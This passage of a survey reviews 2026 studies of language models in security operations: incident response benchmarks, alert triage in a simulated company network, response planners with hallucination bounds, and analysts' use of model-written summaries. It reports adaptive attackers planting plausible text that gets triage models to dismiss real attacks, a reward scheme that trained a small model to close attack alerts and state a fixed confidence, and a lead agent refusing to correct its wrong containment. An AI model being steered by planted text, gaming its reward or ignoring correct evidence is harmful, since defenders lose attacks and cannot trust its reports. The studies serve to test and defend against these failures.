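In tests, somewhat newer models also diagnosed intrusions better than they responded to them, but their typical error was different. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten compromised cloud servers, along with alerts and scan results, and had them report what had happened and write a plan to repair the damage. All 23 scored higher for finding problems than for planning the repair. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best averages, at 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%.

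Wang and colleagues attribute the gap largely to fixes that were incomplete rather than wrong. For example, a model would correctly advise killing a malicious process but fail to block the attacker's outgoing connection or replace the leaked passwords, which the attacker could use to get back in.

The contrast with OpenSec partly reflects the scoring. OpenSec deducts points for wrong containment but not for what the agent leaves undone. SecRespond gives points for correct and complete fixes to known problems, and the models only wrote plans, so an unnecessary action could not break anything. A model could both act on the wrong targets and leave real problems unfixed, and neither test would show both faults.

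Research on IT failures that involve no attacker separates diagnosis from action more clearly. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan et al., 2026) tested models on 302 failures in an online shop built from many small services. The strongest language models named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a method had identified both the service and the type of fault, its repair was invalid 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. For instance, it might restart a service that could not look up another service's address, which does not fix the lookup.

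*SREGym* (2026) reports better results on live systems, where a correct diagnosis led to a successful repair 68% to 89% of the time. After a wrong diagnosis, the agents still succeeded in 22% to 62% of cases, partly because they could observe the effect of a repair and try again. An agent running on Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.88 attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.82 after a wrong one. Trial and error is riskier for containment, because each wrong attempt can interrupt a service while the attacker carries on.

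In a team of agents, the one with the correct diagnosis may not be the one that acts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an exercise in which the lead agent contained a gateway called vpn-gw-1. The analyst agent had a record showing that the malicious activity came from vpn-gw-2 and that the activity on vpn-gw-1 was a routine certificate renewal. When the analyst told the lead this, the lead refused to authorise a change and told the analyst to note the conflict in its own record, so the wrong machine stayed contained. This is a single example, but it shows why a SOC can't assume the response was correct just because one agent recorded the correct explanation.

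### Counting both kinds of harm

In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) propose a score that covers both missed attacks and unnecessary disruption. It combines the attacker's progress, the damage to important systems and the disruption the defender causes, and tracks all three throughout the attack. They used it on two live test networks with seven attacks based on real intrusions.

The defender first applies fixed rules to threats with clear signs. A language model then checks for what the rules missed, using a record of earlier actions and the reasons for them. In one attack, the intruder kept logging back in with a stolen credential. The rules alone ended each session but didn't prevent the next login. The full system detected that ending sessions wasn't working and restricted the credential itself.

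Some correctly diagnosed problems have no safe automatic repair. Boboila and colleagues give the example of a stolen password for the main administrator account of a Windows network. Services and scheduled tasks across the network may depend on that password, and no program can reliably find them all before a reset takes effect. The agent can only restrict the account for as long as the threat lasts and give a human operator enough information to finish the repair. When an action's side effects are easier to foresee, a system can try to predict the result before it acts, as in a later case.

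## A simulated company network: triage when attackers shape the evidence

A triage model can cite its evidence accurately and still dismiss a real attack. Canale had two of Google's models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, triage alerts from a simulated company network. Neither model cited an event that wasn't in the evidence it received, and each removed about 90% of the false alarms. But Gemini 4 closed every alert raised by 31% of the attacks that reached it, and Flash-Lite did the same for 44%.

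### From events to alerts

Canale modelled the company on what Google has published about its own systems. The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 devices, and its 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day, including logins, code reviews, database reads and network traffic. The simulator adds 26 types of attack. In one, an account logs in from Zurich and, 40 minutes later, from São Paulo. In another, somebody uses emergency access to production systems when there is no emergency. The simulator also adds harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as engineers using the same emergency access to fix a real outage. It records which events belong to each attack, so an experimenter can count the attacks lost at each stage.

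Detectors first turn suspicious events into signals, such as "this person is using a new device". A stage called fusion then combines the signals about the same person, device or service into a risk between 0 and 1. A signal with score s gets a lower weight w if its rule fires often:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

where f is the number of times the rule fires per day. The signal changes the current risk r to

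1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Suppose a signal with a score of 0.9 comes from a rule that fires five times a day. Its weight is 0.6, so a person with no earlier signals has a risk of 0.6. A second signal has a score of 0.8 and comes from a rule that fires ten times a day. Its weight is 0.4, which raises the risk to 0.76. Two signals cause an alert once the risk reaches 0.7. The risk halves every six hours, so the same signals six hours apart would raise it to only 0.58 and cause no alert.

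In the main triage test, these stages reduced about 422,500 events a day to 4,732 signals and then to 85 alerts. The model then triaged each alert as described in the first section and added a summary of at most two sentences.

### Closed alerts and lost attacks

The test covered a day and a half and included 73 attacks. Fusion raised at least one alert for 39 of them, and these were the attacks that the model could keep or lose. Many attacks raise several alerts, and an attack counts as lost only if the model closes all of its alerts.

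| Triage | Attack alerts closed | Attacks lost, of 39 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 32.7 |
| Flash-Lite | 31 of 59 | 17 (44%) | 2.7 |
| Flash-Lite with a stricter closing rule | 17 of 59 | 11 (28%) | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 21 of 59 | 12 (31%) | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, with severe signals bypassing it | 22 of 59 | 9 (23%) | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 18 of 46 | 9 (23%) | 9.3 |

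The stricter rule, which requires a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk below 0.9, saved 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had lost but added 4.6 false alarms a day. Working as an agent had a larger effect, raising the share of all 73 attacks that Flash-Lite kept from 30% to 47% and its false alarms from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

These figures all come from one simulated period, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The losses would be hard to notice in a working SOC. With Gemini 4, the share of attacks that reached the analysts' queue fell from 53% to 37%, but the share of alerts in the queue that involved an attack rose from 57% to 88%, which looks like an improvement.

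### What a valid citation proves

A valid citation proves only that the event is in the evidence. The models misjudged what the events meant. For example, the log entries for emergency access look much the same whether or not there is an emergency. When there isn't one, the incident record that should exist is missing, and a model can't cite a missing record. An analyst who opened the cited entries would find them all genuine. Models in AuditBench also cited accurate facts and misinterpreted them, but there the result was false alarms.

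The citations and summary also came after the verdict in the reply, so they could not have shaped it. Gemini 4 could reason briefly before replying, but the citations would not show the analyst how much weight each event had in that reasoning.

The prompt may also have encouraged closing, because it warned the model that legitimate activity often looks suspicious and gave six examples, including emergency access during incidents. Canale tested only one family of prompts, so the effect of this advice is unknown. The background on people's roles, working hours and devices helped. Without it, Flash-Lite kept only 21% of the attacks and still produced the same number of false alarms.

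The models' stated confidence gave little protection against their errors. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Flash-Lite scored 0.25, the score a model would get by always stating 0.5. Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

### Attackers who adapt

The attacker in OpenSec had to follow fixed stages. Canale also tested attackers who could learn the model's verdict and try again with different text. Each model first faced a set of attacks without deception, and the attacker then worked on the ones the model had not dismissed.

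| | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Dismissed without deception | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining attacks dismissed after 1 attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Remaining attacks dismissed within 4 attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Remaining attacks dismissed within 8 attempts | 56% | Not tested |
| The same after all attempts, with the stricter rule | 30% | 8% |

Flash-Lite dismissed 34 of 46 attacks (74%), including those it dismissed without deception. Gemini 4 dismissed 8 of 28 (29%), but its attacker had half as many attempts.

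Plausible context misled the models more than commands did. In a separate test, Flash-Lite dismissed one attack because of fixed commands, and Gemini 4 dismissed none. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) reports a similar gap between planted text that blended in and crude attempts. The prompt's warning to treat every field as untrusted data can stop a model from following instructions in an attacker's text, but the model may still treat the text's claims as true. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) reports that attackers could steer GPT-4o-mini's written summaries more easily than its labels.

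Most attempts failed, with the model classifying the activity as malicious in 85% of attempts against Flash-Lite and 81% against Gemini 4. Repeated attempts could therefore warn defenders. A real attacker would also have more trouble learning the verdict, since a SOC doesn't announce which alerts it has closed.

### What the training rewarded

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,208 alerts from ten other simulated periods. It first learned from examples with the correct answer (supervised training) and then through reinforcement learning. The verdict earned these points:

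| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | 0.5 | 0 |
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | 1 |

If an alert is an attack with probability p, the expected rewards for closing it and for sending it to review are

close: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

review: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing therefore scores higher on average than review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or when p is below 0.4. At p = 0.3, closing averages 0.4 points and review averages 0.15, although three in ten such closures would dismiss an attack. Calling the alert malicious is the best choice only when p is above 0.5.

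A SOC would normally want a much lower threshold for closing alerts. If missing an attack costs 100 times as much as reviewing a harmless alert, closing makes sense only when p is below about 1%. In the training data, 57% of the alerts involved attacks, but in a SOC where nearly every alert has less than a 40% chance of being an attack, a model that followed this reward would close nearly everything.

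The reward also gave points for citing the attack's own events and deducted points for citing nonexistent events. The model learned this part well. In one run, every event it cited in a set of attack alerts belonged to the attacks, yet it closed 86% of those alerts. The training examples for harmless alerts had no attack events to cite, so the citations may have come mainly from the alerts it escalated.

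### Attack types missing from the training data

That run was part of an experiment on unfamiliar attacks, in which the model trained without ten of the 26 attack types. The test used 170 alerts from familiar attack types, 83 from four of the ten omitted types, and 159 false alarms.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
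| Supervised, one pass through the examples | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

Reinforcement learning made the model close more attack alerts in all six runs, while a second pass through the examples made it close fewer. Without special training, Flash-Lite closed 54% of the unfamiliar attack alerts. However, these results cover a narrow range of attacks. Of the 83 unfamiliar alerts, 56 involved emergency access without an emergency, which closely resembles one of the harmless activities listed in the prompt.

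The reward may explain the extra closures, but the evidence is mixed. In two of the six runs, Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5, which lowered the threshold from 40% to about 15%. Compared with otherwise identical runs, the share of unfamiliar attack alerts closed fell from 57% to 43% in one case and rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

The training method, GRPO, partly cancels the effect of a larger penalty. It samples a group of eight answers to the same alert, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread. Suppose seven answers to an attack alert choose review and one closes it. The closing answer gets an adjusted reward of −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5, because a larger penalty increases the spread and the answer's distance from the average in the same proportion. The size of the penalty matters only when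 the eight answers earn at least three different rewards. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward, and rewards differed in at most 39 of the 320 groups in any run.

In the only run where the model had trained on every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts it closed from 27% to 16%. Canale suggests that the method moves a model towards closing alerts at the rate the reward favours, whether it starts above or below that rate.

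Checking this would require the model's own estimate of p, which its answers don't reveal. Every trained version gives a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because every training example contained that number. The confidence requirement in the stricter closing rule therefore never stops these models. Their summaries also repeat a stock sentence from the training examples that gives an analyst nothing to check.

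Canale recommends calculating confidence outside the model's text, for example from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, adjusted using alerts kept out of training. This probability was useless in CrowdStrike's classifier because the model had already reached its answer in the reasoning trace. It may be more informative here because the trained model writes its verdict first, but Canale did not test this.

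### Limiting what the model may close

In the final design, fixed rules decide which alerts the model may close:

1. A rare and severe signal goes straight to an analyst.
2. An alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes to an analyst without a call to the model.
3. The model reviews the remaining alerts and can close one only with a confidence of at least 0.9.

The design also improves fusion. A signal about one person, device or service now adds some risk to others linked to it, so a signal about a laptop also adds some risk to its owner. An attack that touches several linked people, devices or services therefore tends to raise several alerts.

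The detection stages found 127 of the 209 attacks across three simulated periods. The rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, so the verdict determined only whether the other 25 reached them.

| Model at the end of the system | Attacks lost, of 25 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Flash-Lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, one supervised pass | 15 | 2.2 |
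| Qwen3-4B, one supervised pass and reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, two supervised passes | 0 | 10.2 |

Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks still had another alert open, so it lost none of the 25 attacks. That result is still compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 14%. On three new simulated periods, which Canale generated after fixing the design, Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 128 attacks that the earlier stages had found.

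The fixed rules account for only part of Gemini 4's success. Without them, the model judged every alert from the improved fusion stage and lost only four of the 127 attacks. Replacing the simpler form of fusion with the improved one made a larger difference. In one simulated period, it raised the share of all attacks that Gemini 4 kept from 37% to 67%, while false alarms stayed at 3.3 a day.

The rules are more valuable as protection against a model that fails badly. Even if the model closed every alert it was allowed to close, 102 of the 127 attacks would still reach an analyst. The rules also limit what an attacker gains by deceiving the model. Adaptive attackers tried to deceive Gemini 4 about seven attacks in the complete system and got it to close an alert in two of them, but both attacks had another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks are too few to establish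 a success rate. The system missed an eighth attack without any deception when Gemini 4 judged it again, because the model's answers can vary from run to run.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also recommends fixed limits. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. It advises designers to constrain the system's actions with safeguards that don't depend on a language model, rather than rely only on keeping malicious text out.

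Limits matter even more when the model can contain an attack itself. In a simulation based on the earlier triage verdicts, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and left analysts 6 alerts a day to review, but 2 of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC stopped 32 attacks, but containment took a median of 28.7 minutes and analysts had 76 alerts a day to review. Canale would allow automatic containment only in a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

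### Attacks that never reach the model

Most of the attacks that the complete system missed never reached the model, because the earlier stages raised no alert. Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 of the 26 attack types and written the other ten types afterwards. The system detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) from the 16 types used for tuning but only 14 of 81 (17%) from the ten later types, and Gemini 4 did not change either figure.

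Novelty only partly explains the 17%. Three of the ten held-out types showed up only as unusually large data transfers in a single log, and the system had no detector for them. Adding one raised detection across all 26 types from 61% to 69%, but Canale wrote it after seeing the gap, so the improvement does not show how the system would handle new attacks.

The simulation also makes detection easier than it would be in most companies. Every system keeps complete logs, and the records reliably link each device to its owner and each program to its service. The detection stages did far worse on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which provide only one kind of log. With false alarms limited to 100 a day, they detected only 19 of the 169 test intrusions, all in a single alert.

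Attacks are also far more common in the simulation, at about 49 a day in a company of 200 people. If a similar company had one attack a month, the complete system would raise about 174 false alarms that month, at 5.8 a day. It would have a 61% chance of catching the attack if the attack were no harder to detect than those in the simulation.

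## Response planning: checking actions by predicting their results

Canale's fixed rules limit the damage from a model's mistakes, but they don't help the model choose a good response to an attack. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system meant to improve that choice. A model proposes several actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each, and the system recommends the action with the shortest predicted recovery. The model also writes a reason for each action, but the system doesn't use these reasons to compare the actions. The same researchers' *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) adds a rule for when the system should withhold a recommendation and request help.

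### Recovery time and hallucinated actions

The planner starts work after a SOC has detected an attack. It can't see which machines the attacker controls, so it works from logs, alerts and a description of the network. It tracks six stages of recovery, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Containment: the attack can no longer spread.
- Assessment: the team knows how far the attack reached.
- Preservation: the evidence is safe.
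- Eviction: the attacker has lost access.
- Hardening: the same attack would fail next time.
- Restoration: services and user accounts work again.

Recovery time is the total time the actions take until all six stages reach 1. In one example from the paper, assessment and containment together take 1 minute, copying evidence takes 120, eviction and hardening together take 25, and restoration takes 5, for a total of 151 minutes.

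"Hallucination" usually means a plausible but false statement. Here it describes an action that makes no progress. If J(s) is the expected remaining recovery time in state s, and s′ is the state after the action, the action is hallucinated when

J(s) − E[J(s′)] = 0

An example of a hallucination is patching a vulnerability that the system doesn't have. The later paper widens the definition to include actions that lengthen recovery, such as shutting down an unrelated server. Neither definition covers the model's explanation, so a useful action with a false reason doesn't count as a hallucination.

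### The lookahead planner

The planner in the first paper works as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small open model, on 68,000 examples. Some ask for the next action and others for the state of recovery after an action. Attacks on a test network supplied 500 examples, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 wrote the rest.
2. During an incident, the system takes details such as vulnerability numbers from the logs, looks them up in a threat database and adds the results to the prompt.
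3. The model proposes three candidate actions.
4. For each candidate, the same model predicts the next state, proposes a further action, and continues until it predicts full recovery. It does this three times per candidate.
5. An ordinary program averages the predicted recovery times and picks the candidate with the shortest. The model then predicts the new state, and the process repeats from step 3.

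Suppose ransomware has infected a server and the team has disconnected it. The model proposes three next steps, with these invented predictions of how many actions recovery will take:

| Candidate | Three simulated recoveries | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Search network traffic for other infected machines | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Copy the server's disk as evidence | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| Patch a mail server that the attack never touched | 7, 7, 7 | 7 |

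The planner recommends the search. It rejects the patch, a hallucinated action, because the model correctly predicts that the patch won't help.

### What the hallucination bounds guarantee

Hammar and colleagues prove that the planner will choose a non-hallucinated action under four conditions. At least one candidate must be non-hallucinated, there must be enough simulations for the averages to settle, and the real and predicted recovery times must be finite. The fourth condition is

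δ > 2η × J_max × (J̃_max + 1)

Here δ is the least time saved by any non-hallucinated action, and J_max and J̃_max are the longest real and predicted recovery times. The error η is the worst-case sum of the differences between the predicted and real probabilities of each next state. In words, useful actions must save more time than the model's prediction errors could hide.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose both maximum recovery times are 6 and every useful action saves 1. Then 1 must exceed 84η, so η must be below about 0.012. If each action has one certain result, the model must predict that result more than 99.4% of the time, for every state and every action. Gao, Hammar and Li (*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, 2026) fine-tuned a similar model on the same examples, and it predicted 98% of test states exactly. The planner can still work well when the condition fails,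 but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The proof also assumes that δ is positive. An action that lengthens recovery would make δ negative, but the first paper's definition does not count it as hallucinated, because it changes the remaining time. The guarantee therefore assumes that no available action does harm. OpenSec showed that this is a poor assumption for containment.

A separate result deals with the chance that all the candidates are hallucinated. Let h be the model's true rate of hallucinated actions and ĥ the rate that people find when they check L independent samples. Then

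P(h ≥ ĥ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

Suppose 6 of 30 actions are hallucinated, so ĥ is 20%. With ε = 0.277, the right side is 1%, which gives 99% confidence that h is below 47.7%. If each candidate independently has probability h of being hallucinated, the probability that all three are hallucinated is then at most 11% (0.477³). More candidates would lower this probability further.

The independence assumption is weak because some incidents are harder than others. If the model always hallucinated on a fifth of incidents and never on the rest, its overall rate would still be 20%. Multiplying the rates for three candidates would give a 0.8% chance that all three are hallucinated, but the actual chance would be 20%, and proposing more candidates would not lower it.

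### Abstaining when predictions disagree

The planner in the later paper compares the predicted recovery times of the candidates with each other:

consistency = e^(−0.9 × V)

where V is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. The score is 1 if all the predictions agree and approaches 0 as they spread out. At 0.9 or below, the planner abstains. It gets feedback on its preferred action from an expert or from a digital twin, which is a working replica of the network, adds the feedback to the prompt and generates new candidates. Above 0.9, it picks the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery, as before.

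In the ransomware example, the predictions are 5, 6 and 7, so V is 2/3, the score is 0.55 and the planner abstains. It would also abstain if the predictions were 5, 5 and 6, which score 0.82. With three candidates, the score can exceed 0.9 only if the highest and lowest predictions differ by less than about 0.84 actions.

This rule fits awkwardly with lookahead, which rejects useless actions because their predicted recovery times are longer. Under the rule, that difference in recovery times makes the planner abstain, so it acts only when the candidates' predicted times are almost the same. Abstaining can make sense, since a useless candidate suggests that the model hasn't understood the incident. But three useless candidates with identical predictions would get a perfect score, and the planner would act on one of them.

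To set the threshold, Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidates in which the planner's choice was hallucinated. For an error limit of 5%, the threshold is the 96th lowest consistency score. A new hallucinated choice from the same source as those 100 will pass the check at most 5% of the time. This guarantee, like that of the conformal method Li applied to alerts, can fail when an attacker does something new.

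The theorem's 5% limit applies to the share of hallucinated actions that are accepted, not to the share of accepted actions that are hallucinated. Suppose 200 of the planner's 1,000 choices are hallucinated and 10 of those pass, the most the theorem allows. If 390 good choices also pass, 2.5% of the accepted actions are hallucinated. If only 10 good choices pass, the share is 50%.

The limit also covers only one attempt, but the planner tries again after each abstention. If it kept choosing hallucinated actions, the limit over five attempts would be 25%. This figure assumes that every attempt resembles the original 100 sets, although the feedback changes the prompt each time.

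Another theorem concerns whether feedback eventually leads to a good action. It limits the regret, which is the total recovery time lost over K rounds of feedback by trying the planner's choices instead of the best action:

regret ≤ C × √(|A| × K × ln K)

C is a constant and |A| is the number of possible actions. The limit grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the model picks each action with exactly the probability that that action is the best one, given the evidence so far. It also assumes that the feedback is a number that on average equals the time saved.

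Hammar and colleagues make both assumptions only for the theory, and the feedback in their experiments was text. The bound also means little if an action can be any piece of text, because |A| is then enormous. Their illustration of the bound sets |A| to 10. In the experiments, regret levelled off after eight rounds.

### Results on recorded incidents

Hammar and colleagues tested the lookahead planner on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. The datasets contained no response plans, so the researchers wrote the reference plans themselves. They measured "recovery time" in actions rather than minutes, counting each action as 1, or as 2 if it included unnecessary steps.

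| | Average | CTU | CIC | AIT | CSLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead planner | 13.46 | 14.22 | 12.78 | 14.41 | 12.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 19.51 | 13.08 | 15.53 | 16.71 |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 18.42 | 12.71 | 19.09 | 18.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 14.39 | 13.34 | 19.19 | 21.42 |

With the planner, recovery took 17% less time on average than with Gemini, the best of the three larger models. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The planner matched its best rival on CTU and CIC and was furthest ahead on CSLE, a dataset that Hammar helped to create. CSLE's attacks include three software exploits that the researchers had also used to generate training examples, so part of the planner's lead there may come from familiarity with those exploits.

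The paper also reports that 8.4% of the planner's actions were ineffective, compared with 11.12% for Gemini. These figures look mislabelled, because every recovery time in the table equals the matching "percentage" plus about 5. They probably count wasted time units. If so, more than half of the planner's average recovery time of 13.46 was wasted.

Predicting outcomes helped reduce recovery time. The average rose to 20.87 without this step, to 25.68 without fine-tuning, and to only 14.68 without the threat database.

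The abstaining planner averaged 12.02 on the same four datasets, and abstention cut the rate of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%. The planner made an average of 2.24 requests for feedback on why an action would or wouldn't work, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. The larger models apparently didn't receive this feedback, since their best average is the same 16.21 as in the first paper.

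### The same error in the proposal and the prediction

Both planners use one model to propose actions and to predict their results, so a single misunderstanding can affect both steps. The model in the ransomware example might wrongly believe that the attacker got in through the mail server. It would then propose the patch, predict that the patch will complete the hardening stage, and estimate that recovery will take only four actions, so the planner would choose the useless patch. More simulations wouldn't help, because they would rely on the same false belief. AIDA's separate judge could share its investigator's errors, since both run on the same model.

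Research on another task suggests that this is a problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own answers than those of other models, even after the analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing the errors were.

The improvement from 20.87 to 13.46 shows that a model can still catch many of its own bad proposals. It may be easier for a model to recognise a useless action than to avoid proposing one. But if the model is wrong about the attack itself, the planner can't correct the error without information from outside the model.

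The agent that Gao and colleagues built guesses the attacker's tactics from the alerts, predicts which alerts should follow, and compares them with the real ones. If they differ too much, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 suggests a better guess. The agent's recovery times were up to 23% shorter than those of the larger models, but the comparison with real alerts contributed only modestly. The researchers suspect that the plans, typically five actions long, were too short for it to matter. The test data were also recorded logs, so the agent's actions couldn't change later alerts. GPT-5.2 graded the actions as well, so its errors could affect both the agent's corrections and the agent's score.

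Running the commands is a stronger check. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) tested each proposed action in a digital twin of a network with five servers. Their system recovered the network in about 90% of runs, compared with 50% to 65% for the lookahead planner, which relied on the model's predictions alone, and IRCopilot, another language model planner. This is the most direct evidence that the model's predictions miss errors that a real test would catch. However, the researchers also measured success in the twin, so their system could rehearse in the exact environment of the final test, whereas a company's replica would differ from its real network.

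Testing also takes time. In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026), a similar system took 80 to 107 minutes to plan the recovery of a 33-component network. It recovered the network in 86% to 90% of runs, compared with 60% to 72% for the best general model in each scenario. Because ransomware can spread within minutes, a SOC would have to contain the attack first and use this kind of planning for the rest of the recovery.

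### What the written plan explains

Hammar and colleagues intend their planner to advise people, who would still approve critical decisions. Its plans are two or three pages long, while the standard playbooks SOCs follow often exceed 40. The researchers prompt the model to choose an action and explain the choice. In one example, the model recommends copying a machine's disk and memory, and explains that this secures evidence for later analysis and legal requirements.

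The model writes its explanation when it proposes an action, before the program compares the candidates. The explanation may be correct, but it can't include why the program chose this action over the other two. The program chooses only by predicted recovery time, so showing analysts all the candidates with their simulated recoveries would give them a faithful account of the choice, much as Choi's scored claims fully account for a malware verdict.

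That account would explain only the comparison, not why the model proposed those three actions or why it predicted that recovery would take five actions after one of them and seven after another. But analysts can check some of the predictions against events. If the model predicts that disconnecting the server will contain the ransomware, and another machine then starts encrypting files, they know that the rest of the plan is based on a wrong picture of the attack.

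## Incident reports: what human analysts do with a model's account

Hammar and colleagues' planner and many of the systems in earlier sections advise people, but few of the tests so far involved the people who would read the output. The explanation scores in AuditBench, for example, came from a judge model. Analysts might prefer a model's account of an incident to what they would otherwise have, work faster with it, or catch more of the model's errors. One of these benefits doesn't guarantee the others, since analysts can like a well-written summary and approve it quickly even when it hides a mistake.

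### Google's comparison of summaries

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied the last step of an investigation, when an analyst writes a short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. They recruited 18 Google analysts, 12 of whom had at least ten years' experience, and selected 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. An analyst had summarized each incident at the time, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a second summary from the rest of the case record.

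In the first experiment, 15 of the analysts read a case record and then two summaries of it, one by a human and one by a model, labelled only A and B and shown in random order. They chose the better one and explained why. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. For malware incidents they preferred it 79% of the time, while for phishing they were split almost evenly.

The analysts complained in 35% of comparisons that the model had left out important details, and in 42% that it had introduced errors. One summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, although the malware's first stage had run. Another included a claim that a project's owner was improving security, which the record didn't mention. Each incident came up about four times, so these percentages don't give the share of summaries with problems. They include only the problems that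 an analyst noticed and mentioned.

Analysts reported errors in the human summaries in only 4% of comparisons. But in 41% they said the model's summary included useful details, many of which the human summary lacked. The prompt specified two or three sentences without technical words, which may explain why the model left out some technical details.

In the next experiment, analysts wrote 75 summaries by editing the model's draft and 67 from a blank page. When editing, they changed a median of 27% of the draft and reported correcting facts in 59% of cases. Two analysts who had not taken part then compared each of the 75 edited summaries with the original human-written one. They preferred the edited summary in 77% of the 150 comparisons and the human-written one in 11%, and rated the two about equal in the rest.

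This result depends on the judgement of two people, and the comparison gave the joint summaries an advantage. Analysts had written the originals during ordinary work, whereas the editors had a list of what makes a good summary and knew they were in a study. Comparing the joint summaries with the 67 that were written from a blank page, in the same experiment and with the same instructions, would have shown how much the model's draft contributed. The judges compared them only with the originals.

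A general preference for a summary can also hide its factual weaknesses. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 practitioners to list what makes a good analysis report, including a clear conclusion, concrete next steps, and accurate facts with their assumptions stated. A summary can have a clear conclusion and concrete next steps but still get facts wrong or leave assumptions unstated.

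The evidence on speed is weaker. Analysts averaged 250 seconds with a draft and 310 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Kramer and colleagues did not count the errors that remained in the joint summaries, so the study doesn't show how well people correct a model. One analyst valued writing the summary as a chance to check that the investigation had answered its original questions, and a ready-made draft could remove that check.

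Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so the 35% and 42% are poor estimates of today's error rates. But even with better models, it's still an open question how well people find the remaining errors, and analysts may look less carefully if errors become rare.

### Language models in daily SOC work

The Google analysts worked on closed cases, whereas *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 working analysts at eSentire's SOCs in Ireland and Canada sent to GPT-4 over ten months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs* reports that the analysts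 kept the key judgement calls for themselves. The queries show what the analysts wanted from the model, but not whether its answers improved their decisions.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division of work from interviews with 25 practitioners at 17 organisations. The practitioners rated report writing as a useful and feasible task for language models, but most rejected using models for core decisions such as analysing an incident. As they delegated more to models, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks that people miss because they rely too much on the model.

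*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 892 Reddit posts from cybersecurity forums. Opinions about efficiency were 84% positive, and opinions about reliability were 95% negative. One person wrote that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Another wrote that correcting the model took nearly four times as much effort as dealing with incidents. The researchers could not verify who wrote the posts and did not observe anyone at work, so the study does not measure how well these tools perform.

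Two researchers from the University of South Florida joined a university's SOC as junior analysts and helped build an assistant that searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report. They described it at a workshop in February 2026 (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*). They tested it themselves on eight real tickets, working through each once by hand and once with the assistant.

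They report that the assistant saved about 40% of the time, but the saving depended heavily on the order:

| Order | Average time by hand | Average time with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
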